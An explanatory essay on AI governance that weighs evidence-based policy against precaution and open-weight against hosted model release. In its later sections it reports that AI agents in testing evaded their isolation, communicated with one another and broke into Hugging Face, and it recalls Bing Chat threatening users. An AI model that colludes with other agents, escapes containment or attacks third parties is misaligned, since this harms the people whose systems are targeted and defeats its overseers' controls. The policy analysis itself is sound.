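# Evidence, precaution and open access in AI governance

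## What the argument is about, and the terms it uses

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One long-running dispute is over whether governments should wait for measured evidence of harm before they write rules for AI, or regulate serious dangers that are plausible but still unproven. Another is over whether developers should let anyone download powerful models or keep the most powerful ones on their own servers.

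Both disputes flared up in July 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and that anyone could download for free. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models of this kind, partly to prevent a crippling cyber incident. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations defended downloadable models in an open letter. Meta and IBM signed the first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. On 27 July Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, replied to the letter that he too opposed such a ban, but wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently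 capable model, downloadable or not.

Financial interests only partly explain this line-up. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a company that sells chips gains from every additional model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they offer mostly closed models.

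The July argument mixed two questions that should be kept separate. The first is what standard of proof a rule must meet, an old question about regulation in general that also comes up for pesticides and medicines. The second is about distribution: who may hold a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work. People often treat these as one question, probably because banning downloadable models before anyone has shown that they cause harm would settle both at once.

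### Weights, and what people do with them

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple, connected calculating units. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. During training, a program feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file, the code that runs the model and enough computing hardware can use the model without the developer's involvement. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 contributing experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and much of the dispute follows from this difference in cost.

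Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights on additional examples to change its behaviour. It can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the model's safeguards, the measures that stop people from using it for harm. Some safeguards are built into the weights, mainly through refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. Others, such as filters on inputs and outputs, run alongside the model, and a person who runs it on a private computer can leave them off.

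Distillation is the training of a "student" model to imitate a more powerful "teacher" model, using the teacher's outputs. The student's developer needs enough of the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can still lose part of its lead. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.) The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to target only unlawful extraction.

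### From hosted access to full release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, with examples that mostly date from 2025:

- Outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo.
- People can use it only through a particular application or interface, as with the image generator Midjourney v7.
- Other software can send it requests through an API, a programming interface, as with Anthropic's Claude 4.
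- Customers can also fine-tune it through the API, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.
- Anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.
- Anyone can download the weights, the training data and the code, under a licence that limits use, as with BigScience's BLOOM.
- Anyone can download all of these and use them without restriction.

Hosted access includes applications, APIs and fine-tuning through an API. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor and limit how people use it, correct a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the service. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these powers over those copies. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a model down, which hinders casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved.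 The two sides in July agreed on this, and the signatories themselves wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

In practice, the boundary between hosted and downloadable models is somewhat blurred. Someone could steal the weights of a closed model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Developers can also widen access in stages, giving the model to progressively larger groups and checking for problems along the way. In a defender-first release, selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, get the model first so that they have time to repair weaknesses before everyone else gets it.

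### Why "open weight" is not "open source"

Most downloadable models are not open source, though journalists and companies often call them that. In software, source code is the human-readable text of a program, and open-source licences let people use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has applied the same four freedoms to AI. It specifies that, to exercise them, people need the model's parameters, including its weights; the complete code for training and running the system; and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe it.

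An open-weight release only has to include the model's parameters, and sometimes its terms are restrictive. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, under a licence that sets conditions on use. Experts still disagree about how much documentation a model needs to count as "open source" and which use restrictions are compatible with the term.

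This matters because the letter's signatories base part of their case on the history of open-source software, where, they argue, transparency proved more secure than obscurity. A programmer can read source code line by line and see what it does, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. Outsiders who have the weights can test and probe a model far more freely than they could through an API, but without the data and the training code they can tell much less about how it came to behave as it does. The software precedent therefore applies only partly. The risks of openness apply more fully, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights but not the training data.

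### Evidence-based policy

Evidence-based policy bases its rules on systematic observation and analysis. Few people oppose that idea, and the dispute is over the standard of proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a critique of the camp that campaigns under this name, describes that camp as diverse but sharing a reluctance to adopt "highly committal policy absent compelling evidence". The paper includes in the camp Governor Gavin Newsom, who appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI bill, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI.

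Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a search engine already turns up a dangerous recipe, a model that repeats it adds little risk. Researchers can estimate marginal risk by measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task. They give some people the model and others only a tool such as the internet, then compare the results. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before others can use it. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that takes effect when a test shows a stated capability. It lets people who disagree about whether a danger will ever arrive agree in advance on what to do if it does.

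None of this determines how much evidence is enough, which leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early on weak evidence, they may entrench useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle became prominent through environmental agreements. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

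Philosophers divide statements like this into a harm, a state of knowledge and a remedy. In the Rio Declaration, the harm must be serious or irreversible, the knowledge may fall short of full certainty, and the remedy must be worth its cost. Under this principle, a government can't use a lack of full certainty as an excuse for not acting, but it may still decline to act for other reasons, including expense.

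That is the weak form of the principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* also sets out a strong form, under which any scientifically plausible and serious hazard requires precaution. The Wingspread Statement, which Steel prints beside the Rio text, is closer to the strong form. Under it, precautionary measures "should be taken" even where science has not fully established cause and effect, with no condition about cost. Some versions also shift the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to take the risky step must first show that it is safe. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, a university course page, derives that shift from Rio, but Principle 15 does not specify who must prove what. The essay *Precautions & nature* puts the number of definitions at twenty or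 more, not all of them compatible.

Critics call the weak form trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form incoherent, since precautions carry risks of their own. For example, a ban on open-weight models might prevent a cyberattack, but it might also deprive defenders of tools they need to stop one. If both dangers are plausible and serious, the strong principle both requires and forbids the ban. Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk, but concedes that existing accounts of it are too vague to resolve the problem.

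If the weak form is as harmless as its critics say, supporters of evidence-based policy can accept it too. The serious disagreement is about how much evidence a particular rule needs, between "scientifically plausible" and "full certainty". The answer presumably depends on the rule. A ban on a whole category of models needs a stronger case than a duty to publish test results, which imposes little burden and is easy to repeal. Such a duty also produces evidence, which is why Casper and colleagues think it counterproductive to postpone such duties for lack of evidence.

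### Four combinations

The standard of proof and the control of weights are separate questions, so there are four ways to combine the answers. In the summer of 2026, three of them had a recognisable supporter or proposal, but precaution combined with open weights had no clear supporter. The closest was a plan that the White House presented to AI companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described a voluntary review of advanced models with an exemption for open ones. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review consists of government tests, before release, of closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that officials might later extend it to open-weight models that make a leap in capability.

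| | Open weights stay available | Open weights face limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence first** | The signatories of the July letter, who oppose "premature restrictions" (Nvidia) | Amodei's proposal: no ban on the category, mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, and presumably limits on those that prove dangerous (Anthropic) |
| **Precaution** | No clear holder; the White House plan comes closest, with tests before release for some closed models and an exemption for American open-weight ones (Xinhua) | The idea, under discussion in Washington in July 2026, of banning Chinese open models to head off a cyber incident (Forlini) |

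These terms fit some of the events only loosely. The White House review is voluntary, so it is a mild precaution. The proposed ban was still only under discussion in mid-October, when Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the American response consisted of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors.

It is still coherent to support both precaution and open weights, and the letter contains part of the argument for doing so. The signatories warn that a handful of closed models would create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They present this as a danger to avoid and cite no measured harm. Someone who thought such concentration serious and hard to reverse could apply the reasoning of Principle 15 to it and protect open release without waiting for proof of harm.

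Both sides also use the word "evidence", but they may mean different things by it. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they also favour evaluations and red teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. Amodei wants the risk of open models to "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into well-defended networks, but nobody has yet used it to do so. The result would count immediately under Amodei's approach, but on a literal reading of the letter it would not yet justify a restriction, because the test demonstrated a capability and not a harm.

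Amodei's proposal is also partly precautionary, because a mandatory test burdens the developer before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. He applies different standards to different issues. He would use tests to settle the question of open weights, but he would deny China powerful chips now, based on a forecast of what an authoritarian government could do with them.

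## The case for basing AI policy on evidence

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, is one of the best-known advocates of evidence-based AI policy. In her briefing to the United Nations Security Council, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024), she named algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as known risks. She said researchers still understood little about the scale and impact of these risks, and asked for a global research agenda so that governments could target their interventions properly.

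In February 2025 Li gave the opening speech at an international AI summit in Paris. Afterwards she set out three principles for AI policy in an interview published by Stanford HAI, the institute she co-directs (*AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape*, 2025). First, policy should start from "science, not science fiction", so officials have to learn what the technology is before they govern it. Second, it should be pragmatic rather than ideological, with guardrails that still protect innovation. Third, governments should support the whole ecosystem that AI depends on, including universities, the public sector, private industry and the energy supply.

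The third principle also concerns who controls the technology. Li had told the Security Council that a few large corporations and countries do much of the innovation because training takes so much computing power and data. She wanted public investment to spread access. Supporters of open models also worry about concentration, though public computing for universities is a different remedy from releasing weights.

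### What counts as evidence

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani, also of Stanford, and 19 co-authors, including Li, published a fuller version of the argument in the journal *Science*. Bommasani summarised it in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). The argument begins with the fact that policy fields accept different kinds of evidence. In health policy, evidence often means randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. In economic policy it can mean a forecast. So anyone who wants trial-like proof before regulating AI would have to explain why AI policy should resemble medicine more than economics.

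Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had answered that question a month earlier in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, and Li was one of the report's three leaders. Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI evaluation is too immature for the medical standard, so they count any systematic analysis as evidence, including comparisons with earlier technologies, simulations and red teaming. People can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm, they say, without watching one explode.

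Following the first *International AI Safety Report*, Bommasani and Singer's team sorts AI risks into two groups by the strength of the evidence. There is clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The team calls the evidence unclear but growing for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, in which a system acts harmfully without a human directing it. Looking at the same facts about this second group, some experts thought harm to whole societies was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

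The Californian report does not recommend waiting for agreement. Early design choices tend to persist, and the report's main example is the internet, where initial technical decisions stayed in place even after the risks they created became known. A government that waits may therefore find that the important choices have already been made. The report also lists pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as cases in which well-designed rules supported both innovation and public trust.

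### Rules that produce evidence

The *Science* paper mainly proposes that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Four of its mechanisms concern information about models, and each would reveal something the others can't.

Testing a model before release would help show how much marginal risk it adds. The scholars want outside testers to take part and publish the conditions of the test, such as how much time and access they had. If a tester had two days with a model and found nothing dangerous, that could mean the model is safe or that two days was too short.

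Disclosure would show what companies do about the risks they find. Much of this information now stays inside the companies. Published safety plans and test results would let outsiders compare developers, but companies have a reason to describe their own conduct favorably. The California Report, whose motto is "trust but verify", pairs disclosure with independent assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

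Legal protection for outside researchers would help show where AI companies' claims are wrong. Researchers usually have to try to break a safeguard to find out whether it works, but developers' terms of service often forbid this, so they risk losing access or facing legal action. A safe harbour guarantees that people who test in good faith and report responsibly will face neither penalty.

Monitoring a model after release would show how people use it, which no laboratory test can establish. The main tool is adverse event reporting, a system for recording harms and failures as they occur. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing agencies could deal with many of the problems reported, and that the reports would also show where new powers are needed.

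Several events in 2026 show what an incident-reporting system would have to catch. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites that break-in, the RubyGems incident in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June to warn that serious incidents may go unreported. The European Union already requires incident reports, but its rule has gaps, and the institute thinks regulators must close them by interpreting the rule in light of its purpose. If the worst incidents went unreported, policymakers would have a falsely reassuring record.

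### What a speculative rule can cost

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed argument against restricting dangerous models now as a precaution. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades as people and organisations slowly changed how they worked. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, and think rules designed for that picture would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal.

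Policy made without good evidence can direct effort at the wrong risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that terrorists will probably find some use for AI. But information about biological weapons is already widely available online, and restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against terrorists whether or not they use a chatbot. If governments treat bioterrorism as an AI problem, they may focus on AI models and neglect laboratory suppliers. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reads their essay as showing that any AI safety law passed now to prevent catastrophic harm would aim at the wrong targets. This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who support several kinds of transparency and reporting rules.

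Licensing and audits also burden small developers more, because a large company can spread the expense of lawyers and staff over far more revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect licensing to leave fewer companies in the market, which creates a security problem. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, one weakness exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows. The California Report discusses thresholds for deciding whom a rule covers, such as the amount of computing used in training or the number of users. A well-chosen threshold can partly remedy these problems by exempting small companies, but it needs regular revision as the technology changes.

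Rules can also fix categories too early. A law might label all AI used in hiring or insurance "high-risk", even though one program may reject applicants while another only converts scanned forms into text. The label is awkward to change once companies have organised themselves around it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of a rule that was hard to undo is the US restriction of encryption. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay of theirs for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts how the government, fearing that criminals would communicate in secret, restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Because of that reversal, the case only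 partly supports their point. The government was also right that criminals would use encryption, but it underestimated how much everyone else would gain from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers cannot weigh the downsides of preventing an AI catastrophe against its expected harm. That calculation would treat a disaster with a 10% chance of happening as a tenth as bad as a certain one, so it requires a probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules of the game are exact. Neither basis exists for an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

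This objection applies to both sides of the calculation, as the two acknowledge, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction either. The objection supports their fallback, a preference for policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false, but it doesn't show that restrictions do more harm than good.

### Resilience instead of restriction

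According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the policies that best fit this description build resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand a shock and keep functioning. Building resilience means protecting the things an attacker might target before harm occurs, while leaving the AI model itself alone.

Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords, illustrates the reasoning. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, because the harmful plan appears only in the user's other files and programs. Training the model to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

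Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a long list of such measures. They call many of them "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and support for a free press. They separate out another group of measures, including open model releases and wide access to AI for defenders, that would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They "cautiously" favour these too, and want governments to be ready to change course.

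Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed since 2025, mostly in emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they insisted that "normal" had never meant mundane or predictable. The journalist Derek Thompson then discussed whether AI is normal at all in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepted their view of the economy but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that precaution is sometimes warranted, that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still considered restriction a weak main defence because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

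Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 speech to machine-learning researchers. The framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that makes better AI systems. This is also the main point on which the two differ from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, who expect progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research (*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Asterisk).

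By November Kapoor and Narayanan had started a research organisation with Bommasani, partly to measure how close that moment is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and write that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, "must become central". The 2025 essay compared looking further ahead to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Kapoor and Narayanan are now building tools for early warning, which is a more useful response to the same uncertainty.

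### Proof before which rules?

These scholars want more evidence for more burdensome rules, but none of them demands proof of harm for every rule. They would require or encourage testing, disclosure and incident reporting now, even for risks on which they say the evidence is inconclusive.

In their essay on extraordinary intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. By these criteria, voluntary tests before release need little justification, export controls on chips need a modest amount, and licences for models and limits on open weights need a lot. These criteria are a rough version of the proportionality that Steel favours.

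Others who appeal to evidence would require more of it before regulating. The investor Martin Casado and the signatories of the July letter would postpone rules that Bommasani and Li would adopt today. This disagreement is easy to miss because both groups use the same vocabulary, but quoting the *Science* paper in support of Casado's position would misrepresent the paper.

However, the scholars explain how to obtain evidence in much more detail than what to do with it. The *Science* paper praises if-then rules but leaves the link between evidence and action largely to future work, and the California Report takes no position on any particular bill. Kapoor and Narayanan say more extraordinary measures should require stronger evidence, but they don't say what evidence would be enough. A government that followed this advice could end up with excellent tests but no agreed response when a model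 failed one. Kapoor and Narayanan also reasonably ask supporters of restriction how far they would go, for example whether they would limit open weights, require approval for each release, or stop researchers from moving abroad.

### The charge of delay

Critics suspect that the gap is deliberate. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made this charge during the dispute over SB 1047. Calls for "evidence-based policy" had suddenly multiplied, and many of the people making them opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. They implied that lawmakers should not yet legislate against an AI catastrophe because none had happened. Transformer agreed that none had happened but pointed out that such a law is meant to prevent the very catastrophe that would provide the evidence.

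It also proposed testing whether people sincerely want policy to follow evidence by asking them to support if-then commitments. Anyone who refuses may be interested "merely in forestalling any regulation at all". This is a good test because if the dangerous capability never appears, the precaution never takes effect, and companies have paid only for planning and testing.

Bommasani comes closest to a reply in the Stanford HAI interview, where he accepts that people have used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance". The *Science* paper itself cites tobacco and fossil fuel companies. He says his proposals are meant to avoid paralysis when good evidence is lacking. That answers the charge against him and his co-authors fairly well, because they ask for new legal duties, but it doesn't answer it for everyone who uses the phrase.

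The results since then have been mixed. In California, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency, a year after his veto, so the appeal to evidence delayed regulation without preventing it. In Washington, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026, even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They blame a government that has accumulated too many veto points and procedures. "Gather evidence first" works as a policy only if someone pays for the gathering and requires companies to cooperate. If neither happens, the effect is the delay that critics allege.

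### What later events have overtaken

Some of the factual claims behind this position are already out of date. The report that Li co-led stated in June 2025 that models could not independently carry out long projects, "such as multi-day programming or research tasks". That is no longer true of programming, where agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The results for research are mixed. AI systems have proved major theorems, where a computer can check the result, but when Kapoor and colleagues had agents conduct open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor's group intends to repeat the test with newer models.

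The evidence on AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, which the report called "unclear", has also become much clearer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The intrusion was real, and no human attacker directed it. It was not a catastrophe, and it doesn't establish how likely one is.

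The Hugging Face incident weakens a premise of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that risks arise mainly when organisations put AI to use, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face agents caused harm while they were still being tested, before they could be screened in this way. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, so resilience is still relevant, but rules that apply only to deployed products would have come too late.

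Li's contrast between science and science fiction has become harder to apply for the same reason. Her Stanford colleague Rob Reich had already warned against using it too broadly in the same 2025 Stanford HAI discussion. He placed AI consciousness and free will in science fiction but called the dismissal of safety concerns dangerously short-sighted. Sinha (2026) still defended the contrast after the Hugging Face attack, arguing in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of rogue synthetic minds and utopian hype both distort public understanding and derail policy. Sinha may be right about the language, but in early 2025 hundreds of AI agents secretly cooperating to break into another company would have sounded like science fiction, and an official who ignored the possibility for that reason would have been unprepared for the attack in July 2026.

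## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting for proof of harm before regulating is a policy choice, and companies in other industries have prolonged the wait for decades. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies that faced regulation promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then argued that nobody knew enough to act. This works because some uncertainty always remains, and a company doesn't have to show that its product is safe as long as the danger is in dispute.

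To show how little the wording has changed, Casper and colleagues print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess which is about AI. A cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The AI quotation comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. They acknowledged that the risks might justify precaution, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

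S. J. Green was head of research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay before he broke with the company. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco proves less than it seems to, because the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer. No such body of evidence exists for an AI catastrophe, and someone who points this out may be right. Another difference, noted by Hiscott (2025) in *Smokescreen*, is that some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their own products. A cynic might reply that this openness encourages regulators to rely on them for advice. The history of tobacco does show that the company selling a product often knows the most about its dangers and has reasons to keep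 quiet about them, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure.

### What AI research leaves out

Casper and colleagues think the evidence on AI is biased, so a government that relies on it alone will keep missing the same kinds of danger. The evidence is biased partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Such a report would have helped other researchers but embarrassed the company. Disclosure was better after the attack on Hugging Face, when METR published its findings.

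Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a demographic group, but much harder to detect the subtler associations it still makes. Similarly, one review found that many standard safety tests mostly measured a model's general capability rather than its safety. An accident that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

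Researchers' backgrounds can also skew the evidence. Most AI researchers come from a few countries, so they may test a model for bias by race and gender but not by caste, which matters more in India. Many also have ties to the industry. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Casper and colleagues complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 forerunner of the *Science* paper, did not list company affiliations for five of its 17 authors, including Li, a co-founder of the start-up World Labs. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, without saying which.

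All this is reason to expect gaps in the evidence, but not enough to infer what the missing evidence would show. Funding can also bias research in the other direction, since charities worried about catastrophe pay for much of the work on catastrophic risk. And the scholars with company ties recommended disclosure duties that would burden those companies.

### Rules about process and rules about substance

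Casper and colleagues want governments to use the law to produce the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, because a mistaken ban takes something useful away from people, but it is a bad reason to postpone a labelling rule, which is meant to provide information.

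Mistakes also do less harm under process rules. A law that covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power will cover some harmless ones, because computing power is a crude measure of danger. If the law only requires registration, the developers of those models fill in unnecessary forms, but if it forbids release, everyone loses the use of the models.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals about process, none tied to a particular risk. The table gives their assessment of the three jurisdictions that had done the most by February 2025.

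| Goal | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A government institute that studies AI risks | Yes | Partly, proposed only | Yes |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Documents on intended behaviour and basic facts such as scale | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | Partly | Partly | Partly |
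| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Reports on use and effects after release | Yes | No | No |
| 8. Information about security | Yes | Partly | No |
| 9. Information about computing resources | Partly | No | No |
| 10. Documents on shutdown procedures | Partly | No | No |
| 11. Access to these documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public | Partly | Partly | Partly |
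| 12. Power for courts to compare developers' documents | No | No | No |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15. Incident reporting | Yes | No | No |

The EU had fully adopted nine goals and partly adopted five. China and South Korea had fully adopted three each. Britain, Canada and the United States each had an institute and nothing else in force. Brazil had only proposals, in a bill its senate had passed. These scores are based on laws on paper, so the EU counts as having fully adopted incident reporting despite the gaps in its rule. They also predate California's SB 53.

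No jurisdiction had adopted the twelfth goal, which could make the others much more effective. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent in court might obtain the document. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 Californian case, as an example of a company's internal discussion of risks counting against it. Without a duty to document risks, a careful company that writes them down is more exposed than a careless one that doesn't. If every developer had to keep records and a court could compare them, having thin records would become the bigger legal risk.

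Companies may object that 15 duties are too many. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but say this would only mean that policymakers found the evidence persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. This is a good reply, but process rules are harder to separate from substantive ones than they suggest. If a law makes developers wait for an independent assessment before release, and the assessment takes three months, the process rule in effect bans release for three months.

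### The break-even probability

A cheap rule needs less proof than an expensive one that would prevent the same harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs $2 million and would prevent a harm of $500 million. If p is the chance that the harm would otherwise happen, the rule prevents an expected harm of p × $500 million. This exceeds the rule's cost when p is above 2/500, or 0.4%. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of a rule divided by the harm it would prevent. Policymakers only need to know whether the true probability is above that figure.

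This assumes that the rule always prevents the harm. If it prevents the harm only one time in ten, the break-even probability rises to 4%. A ban that always prevents the harm but deprives people of a useful model worth 100 has a net benefit only if the probability of harm is above 20%.

Now suppose the chance of harm is 5%. The ban is a bad idea, since it costs 100 and prevents an expected harm of only 25. But suppose a test that costs 2 can reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the government bans the model only if it fails. The expected cost is then 7: 2 for the test, plus 5 for a 5% chance of a ban. This policy still prevents an expected harm of 25, and its benefits would exceed its costs at any chance of harm above 0.5%. Even a test that missed half of the dangerous models would be worth having.

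So testing can be worthwhile even when the danger is far too unlikely to justify a ban, which supports what Casper and colleagues say about process rules. But testing helps only if the government acts on the result. If it would allow the release whatever the result, it spends 2 on the test without preventing any harm.

### Learning, and decisions that are hard to undo

The example so far assumes that people decide once and for all. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what changes when people can wait and learn. Building on a wilderness is irreversible, so a developer who waits can still build later and may learn in the meantime that the land is worth more intact. Waiting therefore has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits omits. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the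 information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a harm of 500. Releasing it now is worth 60 to its users. Releasing it in a year is worth 50, but by then researchers will know whether it is dangerous. Immediate release has an expected value of 60 − (0.1 × 500) = 10. Waiting is much better, with a 90% chance of gaining 50, or 45 on average. But if the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, so that a dangerous model did a harm of only 50 and brought no benefit, immediate release would be worth (0.9 × 60) − (0.1 × 50) = 49, slightly more than waiting.

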